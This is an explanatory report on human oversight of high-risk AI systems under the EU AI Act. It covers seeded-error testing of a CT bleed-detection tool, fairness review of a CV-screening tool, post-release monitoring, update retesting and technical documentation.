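| Does the stop button restore the order of arrival? | Checklist and a technical test | A day |
| Do users understand the flags and status messages? | Summative test with 30 people | 60 hours of participants' time |
| Can a night team cope when the tool fails? | Simulated shifts with eight teams of four | About 100 hours of participants' time |
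| Do radiologists find the bleeds the tool misses? | Seeded-error study | 720 hours of reading, plus 360 for each expert who checks the scans |

A provider should have to run the seeded-error study when an overseer is the main protection against serious, irreversible harm, as the radiologist is when the software misses a bleed. For software that sorts documents, where someone can easily correct a mistake later, the first two kinds of evidence would usually be enough. Small companies could share the cost of studying questions common to many products, such as how best to word a probability. Each company would still have to test its overseers on the errors its own system makes.

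## Overseeing decisions about jobs, credit and benefits

The AI Act's oversight duty also covers systems that threaten people's rights rather than their health, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or proposes benefit payments. Engineers developed the methods described so far for equipment that can injure people, and some of the methods' assumptions don't hold for decisions about jobs, credit and benefits.

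Suppose a company advertises for warehouse supervisors and receives 400 applications. A screening tool built on a language model extracts each applicant's experience and qualifications from the CV, scores how well they match the job, and recommends the 100 highest scorers. A recruiter can change this shortlist before inviting people to interviews. The tool's vendor is the provider, the company is the deployer and the recruiter is the overseer.

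### Assumptions that no longer hold

Experts can usually establish whether a CT scan shows a bleed, but nobody can find out whether a rejected applicant would have been a good supervisor, because that person never does the job. Banks likewise learn whether borrowers repay, but not whether the people they turned down would have. Benefits decisions are easier to check where the law sets a payment by income and family size, because a second official can work out the right amount. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that the unbiased outcome will be difficult or impossible to identify for many oversight decisions, and they note that the Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable.

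Overseers also see few of the consequences. A recruiter will probably hear about a bad hire but not about a good applicant whom the tool rejected, so the recruiter learns from only one of the two kinds of error.

Software used in decisions about jobs, credit and benefits also has no obvious safe state. When a radiologist stops the CT tool, the hospital goes back to reading scans in order of arrival. But if a recruiter stops the screening tool halfway through, some applicants may already have had a rejection email. A benefits office that stops its software may leave families without money. Returning to purely human decisions also carries a risk of bias, because people discriminate too. The provider can make stopping the screening tool safer by having it hold all rejections until the recruiter has closed the shortlist.

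### Why a single rejection can look fair

The hardest assumption to replace is that an overseer can see the harm in an individual case. Suppose 200 of the applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B (men and women, for example).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Shortlisted | 60 | 40 |
| Rejected | 140 | 160 |
| Share shortlisted | 30% | 20% |

If the tool had shortlisted group B at the same rate as group A, 20 more applicants from group B would be on the list. But nothing shows which of the 160 rejected applicants they would be. Nearly every rejected applicant has some weakness, such as a missing certificate or less experience, and those just below the cut-off could reasonably have been shortlisted or rejected. A recruiter could check all 160 rejections carefully and find each one defensible.

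*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) points out that recognising unequal treatment requires comparison cases, which are often missing, and that group membership often coincides with other differences between people. The legal analysis *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that discrimination is easier to see in totals than in individual cases. This includes discrimination through proxies, such as a postcode that reveals an applicant's likely ethnicity.

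A gap in the totals doesn't prove discrimination, though. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap this large in 2 or 3 of every 100 such shortlists. If each group had only 50 applicants, with 15 shortlisted from one and 10 from the other, each group's rate would be the same as before, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in three.

The groups may also differ in how many of their applicants are qualified. Suppose 80 people in group A and 50 in group B are, and the tool shortlists 56 and 35 of them. The other places go to 4 unqualified people from group A and 5 from group B. Whether this is fair depends on the criterion:

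| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants shortlisted | 30% | 20% | No |
| Equalised odds | Share of qualified applicants shortlisted, and share of unqualified ones | 70% and 3.3% | 70% and 3.3% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 93% | 88% | No |

But the totals would also be 60 and 40 if each group had 80 qualified applicants and everyone on the shortlist was qualified. In that case, the tool would have found 75% of the qualified applicants in group A and only 50% of those in group B.

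When groups differ in this way, a system generally cannot meet all such criteria at once (Narayanan, 2025, *Designing for Ethical AI*). The Act doesn't choose between the criteria, and *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises it for containing no measurable definition of fairness. The provider and deployer therefore have to agree on criteria, with legal advice, before they see any results. Otherwise they could pick whichever criterion the tool meets.

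### How people detect unfair outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. In their framework, sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and response bias is how readily the overseer reports a fault. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either.

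The two problems need different remedies. A recruiter who cannot tell that the tool is treating people unfairly needs better information. A recruiter who suspects unfairness but says nothing, perhaps because the manager wants the job filled by Friday, needs clearer rules and more authority. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need cues they can detect to monitor successfully. In the recruitment example, the main cue is the difference between 30% and 20%, which the recruiter cannot see in any single CV.

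The framework is harder to apply to unfairness than to inaccuracy, because researchers can count hits and misses only if they know which outputs are unfair. Jakob and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a company where employees deserved a pay rise if their average score on three criteria was above 3.5. In the first of five studies, 247 people learned the rule from examples and then reviewed 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, flagging any that might be biased. The panel had denied rises to half the women who deserved them and granted rises to half the men who did not deserve them.

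Across the studies, stereotypes mainly changed how readily people called a decision biased, and had less effect on how well they could tell just decisions from unjust ones. Harm also had a large effect on how readily people called a decision biased, but only a small effect on how well they could tell the difference. In the pilot study, people were more suspicious of denied pay rises than of granted ones, especially when the person denied was a woman. The participants were online volunteers judging human decisions, but they had a clear standard of merit, which recruiters lack. An overseer with similar expectations could fail to notice that a tool discriminates in an unexpected direction, such as against men applying for nursing jobs.

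### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work and decided how much of a small loan's proceeds to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use either.

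In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had performed. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI, and one had the generic AI and a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

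| Group | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women and Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Gender bias disappeared, but nationality bias did not |
| Generic AI | 477 | Discriminated against women and Italians |

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still shifted their choices against women. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that overseers are removing discrimination, because they may be overriding the wrong recommendations.

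The participants' own preferences also influenced their decisions, about as much with either AI as without one. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

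The experiment greatly simplified hiring, and a few euros are a weak incentive. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a study in which people followed AI much more closely, matching a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time, although they chose equally across groups without it. Despite this difference, the AI's bias affected the final decisions in both experiments. The Joint Research Centre's test of a warning also suggests that making overseers aware of a problem, as Article 14 requires for automation bias, is not enough to solve it.

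### Group outcomes and the authority to act on them

Since the pattern appears only in the totals, someone has to look at the totals. This is a task for systemic oversight, and the provider should build a display for it. The display should separate what the tool recommended from what the recruiters did:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Recommended by the tool | 52 | 48 |
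| Added by recruiters | 12 | 4 |
| Removed by recruiters | 4 | 12 |
| Final shortlist | 60 | 40 |

Here the tool recommended the two groups at similar rates, and the recruiters' changes created most of the gap. A provider that tested only its model would have found little wrong. If the tool had recommended 60 and 40 and the recruiters had changed nothing, the final shortlist would have looked the same, but the remedy would have been different.

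Hsee and Li (2022) found in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* that people judge the same decisions differently depending on whether they see the accepted or the rejected candidates. For example, if group A makes up 60% of the shortlist and 47% of the rejections, the shortlist looks unequal but the rejections look nearly balanced. A display should therefore show each group's number of applicants, number shortlisted and shortlisting rate.

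Teodorescu and colleagues propose a dashboard that lets users filter fairness measures by characteristics such as sex or age and see how many people each figure covers. Narayanan used hiring data to examine eight tools that help companies build their own models, and found that very few had dashboards for comparing groups. With most of them, users had to find bias themselves.

Some employers don't record characteristics such as ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) combines decision records with other data to assess differences between groups when this information is missing. Where employers do have the data, the software should hide it from recruiters and show the reviewer only totals. A recruiter who could see the current gap between groups might try to close it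 by choosing the next few people because of their group, which could itself be unlawful.

How often to review results depends on the number of applicants. If the true shortlisting rates were 30% and 20%, comparing 200 people per group would clearly distinguish the gap from chance only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 300 people per group, or about 1,250 if the rates were 30% and 25%. A large employer might review results every quarter, while a small one might never have enough applicants. The provider could pool results from several customers if its contracts and the law allow it, but the pooled results could hide a problem at one company.

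The reviewer must be able to suspend the tool, have the provider change it, and reopen rejected applications. An ordinary recruiter usually has none of these powers. The company should also decide in advance what triggers an investigation. A long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law is to look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. In the example, the ratio is two-thirds. The rule doesn't determine whether a gap is lawful in Europe, but the company could use it as a starting point.

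### What transfers and what to add

Most of the established methods still work, provided that the team looks beyond the person at the screen.

| Method | Use for the screening tool | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Use specification | Covers the jobs, languages and CV formats the tool can handle, and recruiters with 400 applications and two days to read them | Describe the applicants and the groups to compare |
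| Task analysis | Shows that reading 100 shortlisted CVs takes 5 hours at three minutes each, and reading the other 300 takes 15 | Give the review of group outcomes to a named person |
| Scenario analysis | Includes a tool that misreads a two-column CV and a recruiter who never opens it | Include harm across many decisions, and overseers who act on their own bias |
| User testing | Checks whether recruiters notice planted errors | Plant a pattern that affects one group, and test the reviewer as well |

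The provider can also create the missing comparison cases itself. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) told language models to act as recruiters and rate candidates from 1 to 10. The profiles were identical except for gender or race, so the test could reveal unequal treatment even if nobody knew who was best for the job. A provider could run thousands of such pairs before release. These pairs would not reveal every proxy for gender or race, so the provider should also vary details that are more common in one group, such as career breaks.

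Job applicants can also help identify errors because they know what their CVs said, whereas a patient may be unconscious when a medical tool makes an error. If the company explains that it found no forklift licence, the applicant can reply that the licence is on page two. A score of 41 alone gives the applicant nothing to correct. The company should fix the individual decision and report the error to the provider, because the same fault may affect hundreds of other CVs. It should not treat a lack of complaints as proof of fairness, since many people never appeal and applicants cannot see how the tool treated others.

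To limit the overseers' own bias, the software can hide names and photographs while recruiters review applications, and prompt them for a job-related reason whenever they change the shortlist. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. One recruiter may handle too few applications to show a clear pattern, so a team's results would often be more reliable.

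### Questions for providers

A non-binding guideline on human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, uses a system for granting aid to families as one of its examples. AESIA (2025) recommends that an official review each proposed payment before it takes effect, and that the system record the proposal and the final decision. Officials should be able to see how consistently the system treats similar families. Families should be able to learn why they received a certain amount, or what would have to change for a rejected application to succeed. The system also needs an immediate off switch and a continuity plan for restoring the service.

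The guideline's most distinctive suggestion is a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment. In its example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice and correct it. Seeded-error tests like this suit benefits well because the right amount is often known. But the example tests only whether officials notice an error in one case. A provider could also lower the proposed payments for one group by 10% across several hundred test cases and check whether the person who reviews the totals finds the pattern.

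In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The table paraphrases five of the questions and suggests answers for the screening tool.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| At which stages does human oversight take place? | Applicants confirm what the tool extracted from their CVs, a recruiter checks the shortlist, and a manager reviews group outcomes every quarter. |
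| How do users learn that two scores are too close to separate? | The tool puts these applicants in one band instead of ranking them. |
| How do you log overrides? | The software stores the recommendation, the recruiter's decision and the reason. |
| What happens to applications processed before a stop? | The company holds all rejections and checks the affected applications again. |
| Does monitoring include applicants' appeals? | Yes, sorted by the type of error and the stage at which it occurred. |

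Like other checklists, the toolkit cannot show whether overseers detect unfair treatment, and Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation to future work.

They also identify a problem that interface design cannot solve. A provider that builds its tool on another company's language model is still responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but the Act entitles it to only a limited part of the model's technical documentation, while the fuller version goes to the authorities. The provider may therefore be unable to explain to a recruiter why two similar CVs received different scores. It can negotiate for more information in its contract with the supplier, although a small company may have little bargaining power. If it cannot get enough information to support the oversight it promises, it should choose another model or keep the language model out of the scoring, for example by using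 it only to extract qualifications that applicants can check.

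## Keeping the evidence valid after release

A seeded-error study shows how well one group of people oversaw one version of a system during one period. A year later, the hospital may have bought another scanner, the CT tool may be running a model two versions newer, and the radiologists may have got used to the tool's flags. The provider then has to find out how much of its evidence is still valid.

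### How the older fields keep their evidence current

EU law requires medical device manufacturers to keep collecting information after release. It counts both broken parts and use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features as incidents. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, and any significant rise in less serious ones, to the authorities. In December 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU's member states, issued MDCG 2025-10, its first guidance devoted to post-market surveillance. It covers what a surveillance plan must contain and how the findings feed into risk management, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG guidance*.

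Reports can also lead regulators to ask for better tests. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps. It traced many of them to design faults, including confusing interfaces, and in 2010 asked manufacturers for more evidence on how new pumps would work in actual use. Reporting is less likely to reveal an overseer's mistakes. If the CT tool and the radiologist miss the same bleed, the hospital may learn of the bleed only when the patient returns, and staff may record the error as an ordinary misdiagnosis.

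Plants review the performance of their alarms and approve each alarm change in advance. US rules for plants with highly hazardous chemicals apply similar controls to equipment and procedures. Before a change, the company must record the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and train the operators it affects. The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", a part that meets the original design specification. An AI provider should not copy this exemption, because a new model can meet the original specification of 90% sensitivity and still miss bleeds that the old one caught.

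Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A hospital could similarly let radiologists report that they nearly accepted a wrong AI output, without this affecting their appraisal. Airlines also retest their pilots, normally every six months in Europe. Since 2019, US airline pilots have had to practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, the problem the crew of Air France flight 447 faced.

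### Why evidence about AI oversight goes out of date

Drift can change how often overseers encounter errors even if nobody changes the model. Suppose the hospital starts scanning every older patient who has had a fall. This adds 500 scans a week, of which 10 show a bleed. If the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, it now raises 238 flags a week instead of 180, and the share of correct flags falls from 50% to 42%. One in 115 unflagged scans now shows a bleed, compared with one in 82 before.

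The provider tested its overseers when half the flags were correct, so it no longer knows how they respond to a typical flag. Bleeds that the model misses are now rarer among the unflagged scans, so the prevalence effect suggests that radiologists will overlook a larger share of them. Drift can also make the model less accurate.

An update can make test results out of date even if the screen looks the same. The seeded-error study used 72 bleeds that the old version had missed in 7,200 scans. On those scans, the new version described earlier, with 93% sensitivity, would miss only about 50 bleeds, but the old version had caught 36 of them. The study would therefore have tested radiologists on only 14 of the new version's misses.

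Overseers also adapt. Suppose that during the study radiologists find 80% of the bleeds the tool misses, but after a year of working with it they find only 60%. The number of bleeds that nobody reports would double from 104 to 208 a year. Tests of the model alone could not reveal this, because the tool would not have changed.

### Deciding what to retest after an update

The provider of the CT tool could handle each update in four steps.

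1. Record what has changed in the model, its training data, the threshold, the interface and the intended use.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same stored scans, and examine every scan on which their outputs differ. Count the new misses, the new false flags and the total number of flags, for each scanner and patient group.
3. Go through the hazard-related use scenarios and mark those that the change could make more likely, more harmful or harder to handle.
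4. Inform users if the tool's behaviour has changed but the existing test results still cover the errors they will meet. Repeat part of the user testing if the results no longer cover some scenarios, and all of it if the overseer's job has changed.

| Update | Scenarios affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A security fix leaves the output on all 7,200 stored scans unchanged. | None | Log the change. |
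| The tool accepts one more type of scanner, and tests show a similar pattern of errors. | Relying on what one knows about the old version | Inform users, and audit more scans from that scanner for a month. |
| The loose threshold replaces the current one. | Dismissing a correct flag after several false ones | Inform users, check the time budget again and repeat the tests of how people respond to flags. |
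| The screen words the probability differently. | Misreading the score | Test that screen again with 15 radiologists and 15 trainees. |
| A new model raises sensitivity to 93% but misses different bleeds. | Overlooking a bleed on an unflagged scan; relying on what one knows about the old version | Inform users, and repeat the reading test with the new misses. |
| The tool reports low-scoring scans as clear without a radiologist. | All | Start again from the use specification and repeat all the testing. |

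The notice to users should tell them what to do differently. A radiologist can act on "This version misses more bleeds on images blurred by movement, so search those scans with particular care," but not on "Improved performance."

For the new model, the provider could build three sets of 240 scans, each with 12 of the 36 new misses, and have 15 people read them under the same design as before. This would take 360 hours of reading instead of 720, but it would produce only 180 readings of missed bleeds with the tool and 180 without. The uncertainty would therefore grow from about 6 percentage points either way to about 8. Under the original limit of 10 points, the new version would pass only if the measured drop was 2 points or less.

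A provider that released such a model every month would need 4,320 hours of reading a year. It would do better to combine the changes into one or two larger updates, except for urgent fixes. The hospital should also tell the provider about its own changes, such as a new shift pattern, because these can affect the same scenarios.

### Planned changes and substantial modification

Under the AI Act, a system also needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Those requirements include human oversight (Article 14), so an update that made wrong outputs much harder to catch could count as a substantial modification, even if it made the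 model more accurate.

According to MDCG 2025-6, a set of answers about how the AI Act and the device regulations fit together, changes that a manufacturer determines in advance are not substantial modifications if the manufacturer specifies them clearly and the initial assessment covers them (MDCG, 2025). The technical documentation should describe the expected initial performance and how the manufacturer will validate and manage the changes. The Act's explicit exemption concerns systems that continue to learn after release, whereas the CT tool changes only when the hospital installs an update. But the Act's definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so planning the tool's updates in advance should help too.

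The guidance does not mention user tests in this context, but a provider could build them into the plan. For the CT tool, the plan might allow a new version without further user testing if it met four conditions:

- sensitivity and specificity are at least 90%
- it raises between 150 and 210 flags a week on a standard set of scans
- the screen is unchanged
- no more than a fifth of its misses are bleeds that the tested version caught

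The version with 93% sensitivity would fail the last condition because 36 of its 50 misses are new, so the plan would require the shorter reading test before release. If the plan listed only accuracy targets, this version would pass without that test.

It is unclear what counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on the subject, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, gives no publication date for them. MDCG treats substantial modification as separate from the tests for changes in device law, so OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) advises manufacturers to assess every change under both.

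### What to measure in use

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to check that the system still meets the high-risk requirements, including the one on human oversight. Deployers must also monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant. The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so providers must currently choose their own measures.

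According to MDCG, the main addition to existing device surveillance is the need to detect interactions with other AI systems. For example, a hospital might install a second tool that drafts reports and writes "no bleed" whenever the CT tool raises no flag. The radiologist would then see two tools agree, although only one of them had looked for a bleed.

Four measures can help a provider follow the oversight itself, although each can mislead.

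| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate: the share of outputs that overseers change | A sudden change in the model or in how people use it | A low rate can mean few errors or little checking. |
| Review time: how long the overseer has each case open | Readings too short for a proper search | A scan may stay open during a phone call, and an expert may be both quick and right. |
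| Detection of seeded errors: the share of planted errors that overseers catch | Whether overseers still find known misses | Overseers may recognise the planted scans, and the results build up slowly. |
| Alert load: alerts per person per hour, from all programs | Too many alerts for one person | An average hides the worst nights, and a fall may mean that the tool is missing bleeds. |

The override rate is the easiest of these to collect and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose at each of two hospitals, radiologists read 820 unflagged scans in a week and report a bleed on 2 of them.

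| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged scans | 820 | 820 |
| Bleeds among them | 2 | 10 |
| Bleeds that radiologists report | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Bleeds that nobody reports | 0 | 8 |

Hospital A has a very good model and careful radiologists. At Hospital B, the model misses five times as many bleeds and the radiologists overlook most of them, but both hospitals have the same override rate. An independent second reading can tell the two hospitals apart. If each hospital audits 100 unflagged scans a week for ten weeks, Hospital A should find no unreported bleeds and Hospital B about 10.

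Seeded errors also help, but they take time to produce enough data. With five seeded scans a week, a hospital gets 65 readings in a quarter. If radiologists normally find 80% of these bleeds, a result of 70% in one quarter could easily be chance. Review time can help explain such a result. If the typical time on an unflagged scan has also fallen from three minutes to one, radiologists are probably searching less carefully.

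If managers use these figures to rank individual radiologists, the radiologists can raise their override rate by dismissing more doubtful flags, which would make the figure useless and could harm patients. It would be safer to report results for whole teams and give individual results only to the person concerned. The Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but the hospital would need to keep them for more than a year to compare one winter with the next.

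### Loss of skill

The best-known medical evidence that relying on AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. They compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

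Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused this drop, a few months of part-time use made experienced doctors worse at finding adenomas on their own.

The study cannot establish the cause, because the patients and working conditions may also have changed. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI, which is also below the original rate. The centres had become much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in three months compared with 795 before, and hurried or tired doctors may find fewer adenomas. The result justifies monitoring unaided performance, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much skill a radiologist would lose.

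Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) later studied how AI assistance affects people who are still learning. They had 52 software developers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Developers who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to do better than those who left the coding to it. The study covered a single short session and measured learning rather than the loss of existing skills, but it suggests that hospital trainees who have always had the CT tool may never develop the skill needed to notice its misses.

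Different skills may also fade at different rates. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual control skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Similarly, people overseeing an AI system may lose the judgement needed to recognise a wrong output before they forget how to use the software.

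The tool-free shifts suggested earlier would give radiologists practice but measure their skill only roughly. If one shift in ten ran without the tool, the radiologists would meet about 52 bleeds a year of the kind it misses, enough to estimate the share they find to within about 11 percentage points. An annual test on stored scans, similar to a pilot's simulator check, could include far more of these bleeds.

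### Keeping one technical file

IEC 62366-1 requires manufacturers to keep the results of their usability work in a usability engineering file. The AI Act requires technical documentation (Annex IV) and instructions for use (Article 13). Much of the same material can be used in all three.

| Usability engineering file | Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Instructions for use (Article 13(3)) |
|---|---|---|
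| Use specification | Point 1: intended purpose and general description | Intended purpose and requirements for input data |
| Description of the interface | Point 1: user interface | Information for interpreting the output |
| Hazard-related use scenarios | Points 3 and 5: foreseeable unintended outcomes and risk management | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks |
| Oversight controls and the reasons for them | Points 2(e) and 3: human oversight measures | Human oversight measures |
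| Plans and results of user tests | Point 2(g): validation and testing | No specific item |
| Decisions about updates | Points 2(f) and 6: planned changes and changes over the life cycle | Planned changes, maintenance and software updates |
| Measures to watch in use | Point 9: post-market monitoring plan | How to collect, store and interpret logs |

Point 2(g) requires the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other high-risk requirements. The results of the seeded-error study therefore belong there, although Annex IV does not mention such studies. The provider must state the tool's accuracy in the instructions, but no item specifically requires the provider to tell a hospital how often overseers caught the tool's errors. The provider should add this result to the description of the oversight measures, along with the software version and the reading speed in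 the test.

MDCG 2025-6 says that the device regulations require manufacturers to apply usability engineering principles to AI devices, and that those regulations and the AI Act all require them to document the process and its results. The guidance, which is not legally binding, also says that manufacturers should draw up a single set of technical documentation, and strongly encourages them to add the AI Act's requirements to their existing procedures. It treats human oversight as a way to control risk, with the same order of priorities as IEC 62366-1. It warns that a highly autonomous surgical system should not let people intervene during critical parts of an operation if this would put the patient at risk. The file for such a system should therefore explain when the stop control is disabled, and why.

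A company can release a system without anyone outside the company examining its oversight evidence, even if the file is complete. The independent bodies that certify devices in the middle risk classes review the technical documentation of only a representative sample, and MDCG confirms that this also applies to AI devices. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which the European Union has told the Commission to create, but they must still show that their systems meet Article 14.

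MDCG said in June 2025 that it would continuously update its answers, but it does not appear to have revised them since the 2026 amendments. OpenRegulatory still treated the original text as current on 12 August 2026. Several answers are now out of date:

- The guidance says the high-risk requirements will apply to medical devices from August 2027, which is now a year too early.
- It bases the exemption for older products on when each individual unit reached the market, whereas the amended rules count from the first unit of the same type and model.
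- It expects the Commission to adopt the monitoring template by February 2026.

Manufacturers can still use the answers on usability engineering and the single technical file, because the amendments did not change the basis for them. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law by 1 August 2027, and MDCG may wait for them before it revises the other answers.
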